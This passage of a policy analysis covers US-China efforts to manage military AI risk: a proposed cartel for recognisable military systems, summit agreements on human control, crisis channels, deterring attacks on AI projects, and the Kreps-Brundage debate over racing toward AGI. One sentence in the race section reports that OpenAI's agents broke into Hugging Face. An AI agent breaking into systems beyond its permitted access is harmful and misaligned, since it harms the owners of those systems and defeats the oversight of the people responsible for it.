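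Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI itself. This would move AI into the lower row of Jervis's table, where attack and defence look different. The leading states and companies would form a cartel to enforce common standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved systems, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help pay for compliance.

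The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a precedent for making weapons easier to recognise. It required bombers with long-range cruise missiles to look different from those without them. The United States never ratified the treaty but observed it for several years. The US Air Force added a curved fairing where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52s met the body, so that the Soviets could tell them from other B-52s by satellite.

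But an army can secretly use an unmarked civilian model, whereas it is hard to hide the conversion of an ordinary bomber into a missile carrier. Anyone can also download and change many Chinese and American models. The cartel would need the two governments, the main AI companies and probably the chipmakers to agree, and its members would have to trust one another enough to turn away profitable customers. The cartel seems more likely to work for weapons with special hardware, such as drones, than for software that plans a campaign.

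### What the two presidents have agreed

Other measures would leave the race alone and try to stop a crisis from turning into a war. The two governments have announced several, but most are promises to write or build something later:

| Measure | Announced | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons** | November 2024 | A political statement with no means of checking |
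| **AI incident channel** | September 2026 | Agreement in principle, with scope and operation unclear |
| **Military crisis memorandum** | September 2026 | An announced agreement to sign one |
| **Human involvement in military AI decisions** | November 2026 | An American account of what the presidents agreed |
| **Action plan for "strategic stability"** | November 2026 | An agreement to draw one up |
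| **Dialogue on nuclear risks with Russia** | November 2026 | A joint declaration with no timetable |

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in 2024, they stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this easily because neither country wanted to let a machine launch them. Brundage treats the statement as an early step towards a norm of human judgement over the use of force. But it does not cover the danger that a president in full control of the decision could act on a false warning from software.

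In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The second version is much weaker, because an admiral could approve an operation and then let software choose every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

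China's official account included Xi's call for human control of AI but did not mention military decisions. It said the two sides had "agreed to map out an action plan" for strategic stability (China Military, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

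It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting. The two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House then said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance that dialogue, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good. But neither China's account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks on his return mentioned a separate session.

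The incident channel had also made little progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as an agreement in principle to explore a way to share information about serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to enikos.gr's *G20*. Tariff cuts and the trade truce seemed likely to take up much of that meeting.

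### What a crisis channel can do

A message through the channel helps only if it changes what the other side believes. In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis, Chinese officials put the chance of attack at 47%, above the 31% at which striking first became the better choice. Suppose Washington sends an explanation that a government would be three times as likely to send after an accident as before an attack. The estimate falls to 23%, and China waits. If a government would be equally likely to send it in either case, the estimate stays at 47%.

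A message is more convincing when the other side can see actions that match it. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the direct line to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help it. The Soviets could watch the aircraft and see that they did what he had said.

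A crisis channel also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A channel would be more useful if technical staff on both sides routinely used it for minor incidents. Triolo thinks it could survive a period of high tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. That would avoid delays among lower-ranking officials, but the leaders would have to judge a technical explanation within minutes.

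### Three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on a country's AI projects into three groups. The country can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that attacking is unnecessary.

A country can protect its projects with stronger buildings, backup sites and concealment. This can create a security dilemma, because a country planning to dominate others would protect its projects too. Building a data centre inside a mountain might keep it safe from bombs, but a rival country might wonder why it needed so much protection. Concealment is worse because it also makes sites harder to monitor. Telling inspectors about backup sites would avoid some of that harm.

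Threats work poorly against secret attacks. In the earlier sabotage example, suppose retaliation would leave the saboteur worse off by 0.3. Sabotage is never worthwhile if the victim is certain to identify the saboteur, but if the chance of identification is only 40%, sabotage is worthwhile when the victim's chance of a breakthrough is above 57%. A country could strengthen its threat by entering a potential attacker's networks in advance, ready to hit back, but this could look like preparation for an attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction increases this danger because it involves threatening to act before anyone has attacked.

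Reassurance could include openness about AI projects, shared technology or a promise not to attack, as Mazarr proposes. Of the three methods, only reassurance directly addresses a rival's fear, but it also depends most on the rival's cooperation. Openness can reveal targets to an enemy, and a peacetime promise may not hold after a breakthrough. The methods could support each other if used in the right order. A country that first builds good backups can more safely show inspectors where its main sites are, because an attack on those sites would no longer stop its work.

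### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps wants to shorten the period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have come or what they would do with an advantage. She therefore favors moving quickly toward AGI, as long as governments and companies can see one another's test results, computing power and other signs of progress. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

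Brundage thinks speed is the danger because competing companies cut corners on safety and security, and competing countries would do the same with higher stakes. He points out that around 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also adopted policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. OpenAI's delays to Astra in 2026 show that a company can still slow down under pressure, but they came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

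Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they assume different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Speeding up the race to cut 20 years of suspicion to five is a different proposal if the race may have only a year or two left.

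Which of them is right also depends on how much speed raises the annual risk of catastrophe. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years with a 1% risk each year, or 18% overall. If a fast race lasts five years and doubles the annual risk to 2%, the total falls to 10%, and Kreps is right. At 5% a year, the total is 23%, and Brundage is right. Nobody knows the real figures, but Powell's result about sudden shifts in power suggests that the annual risk would rise.

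Kreps's hope that AGI would calm crises is also hard to rely on. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American simulation of Chinese behaviour, and in experiments, adding a deadline or a single sentence has changed language models' choices. Kreps suggests that governments and companies build their own simulations and voluntarily share rules for testing them, so that nobody has to depend on a rival's system.

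Her argument is weakest on openness. The United States could speed up alone, but openness requires both countries to let each other see their progress, and she accepts that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose ground. She proposes small steps that each side can verify. But if the two countries could watch each other well enough to race safely, they could probably also do it well enough to slow down.
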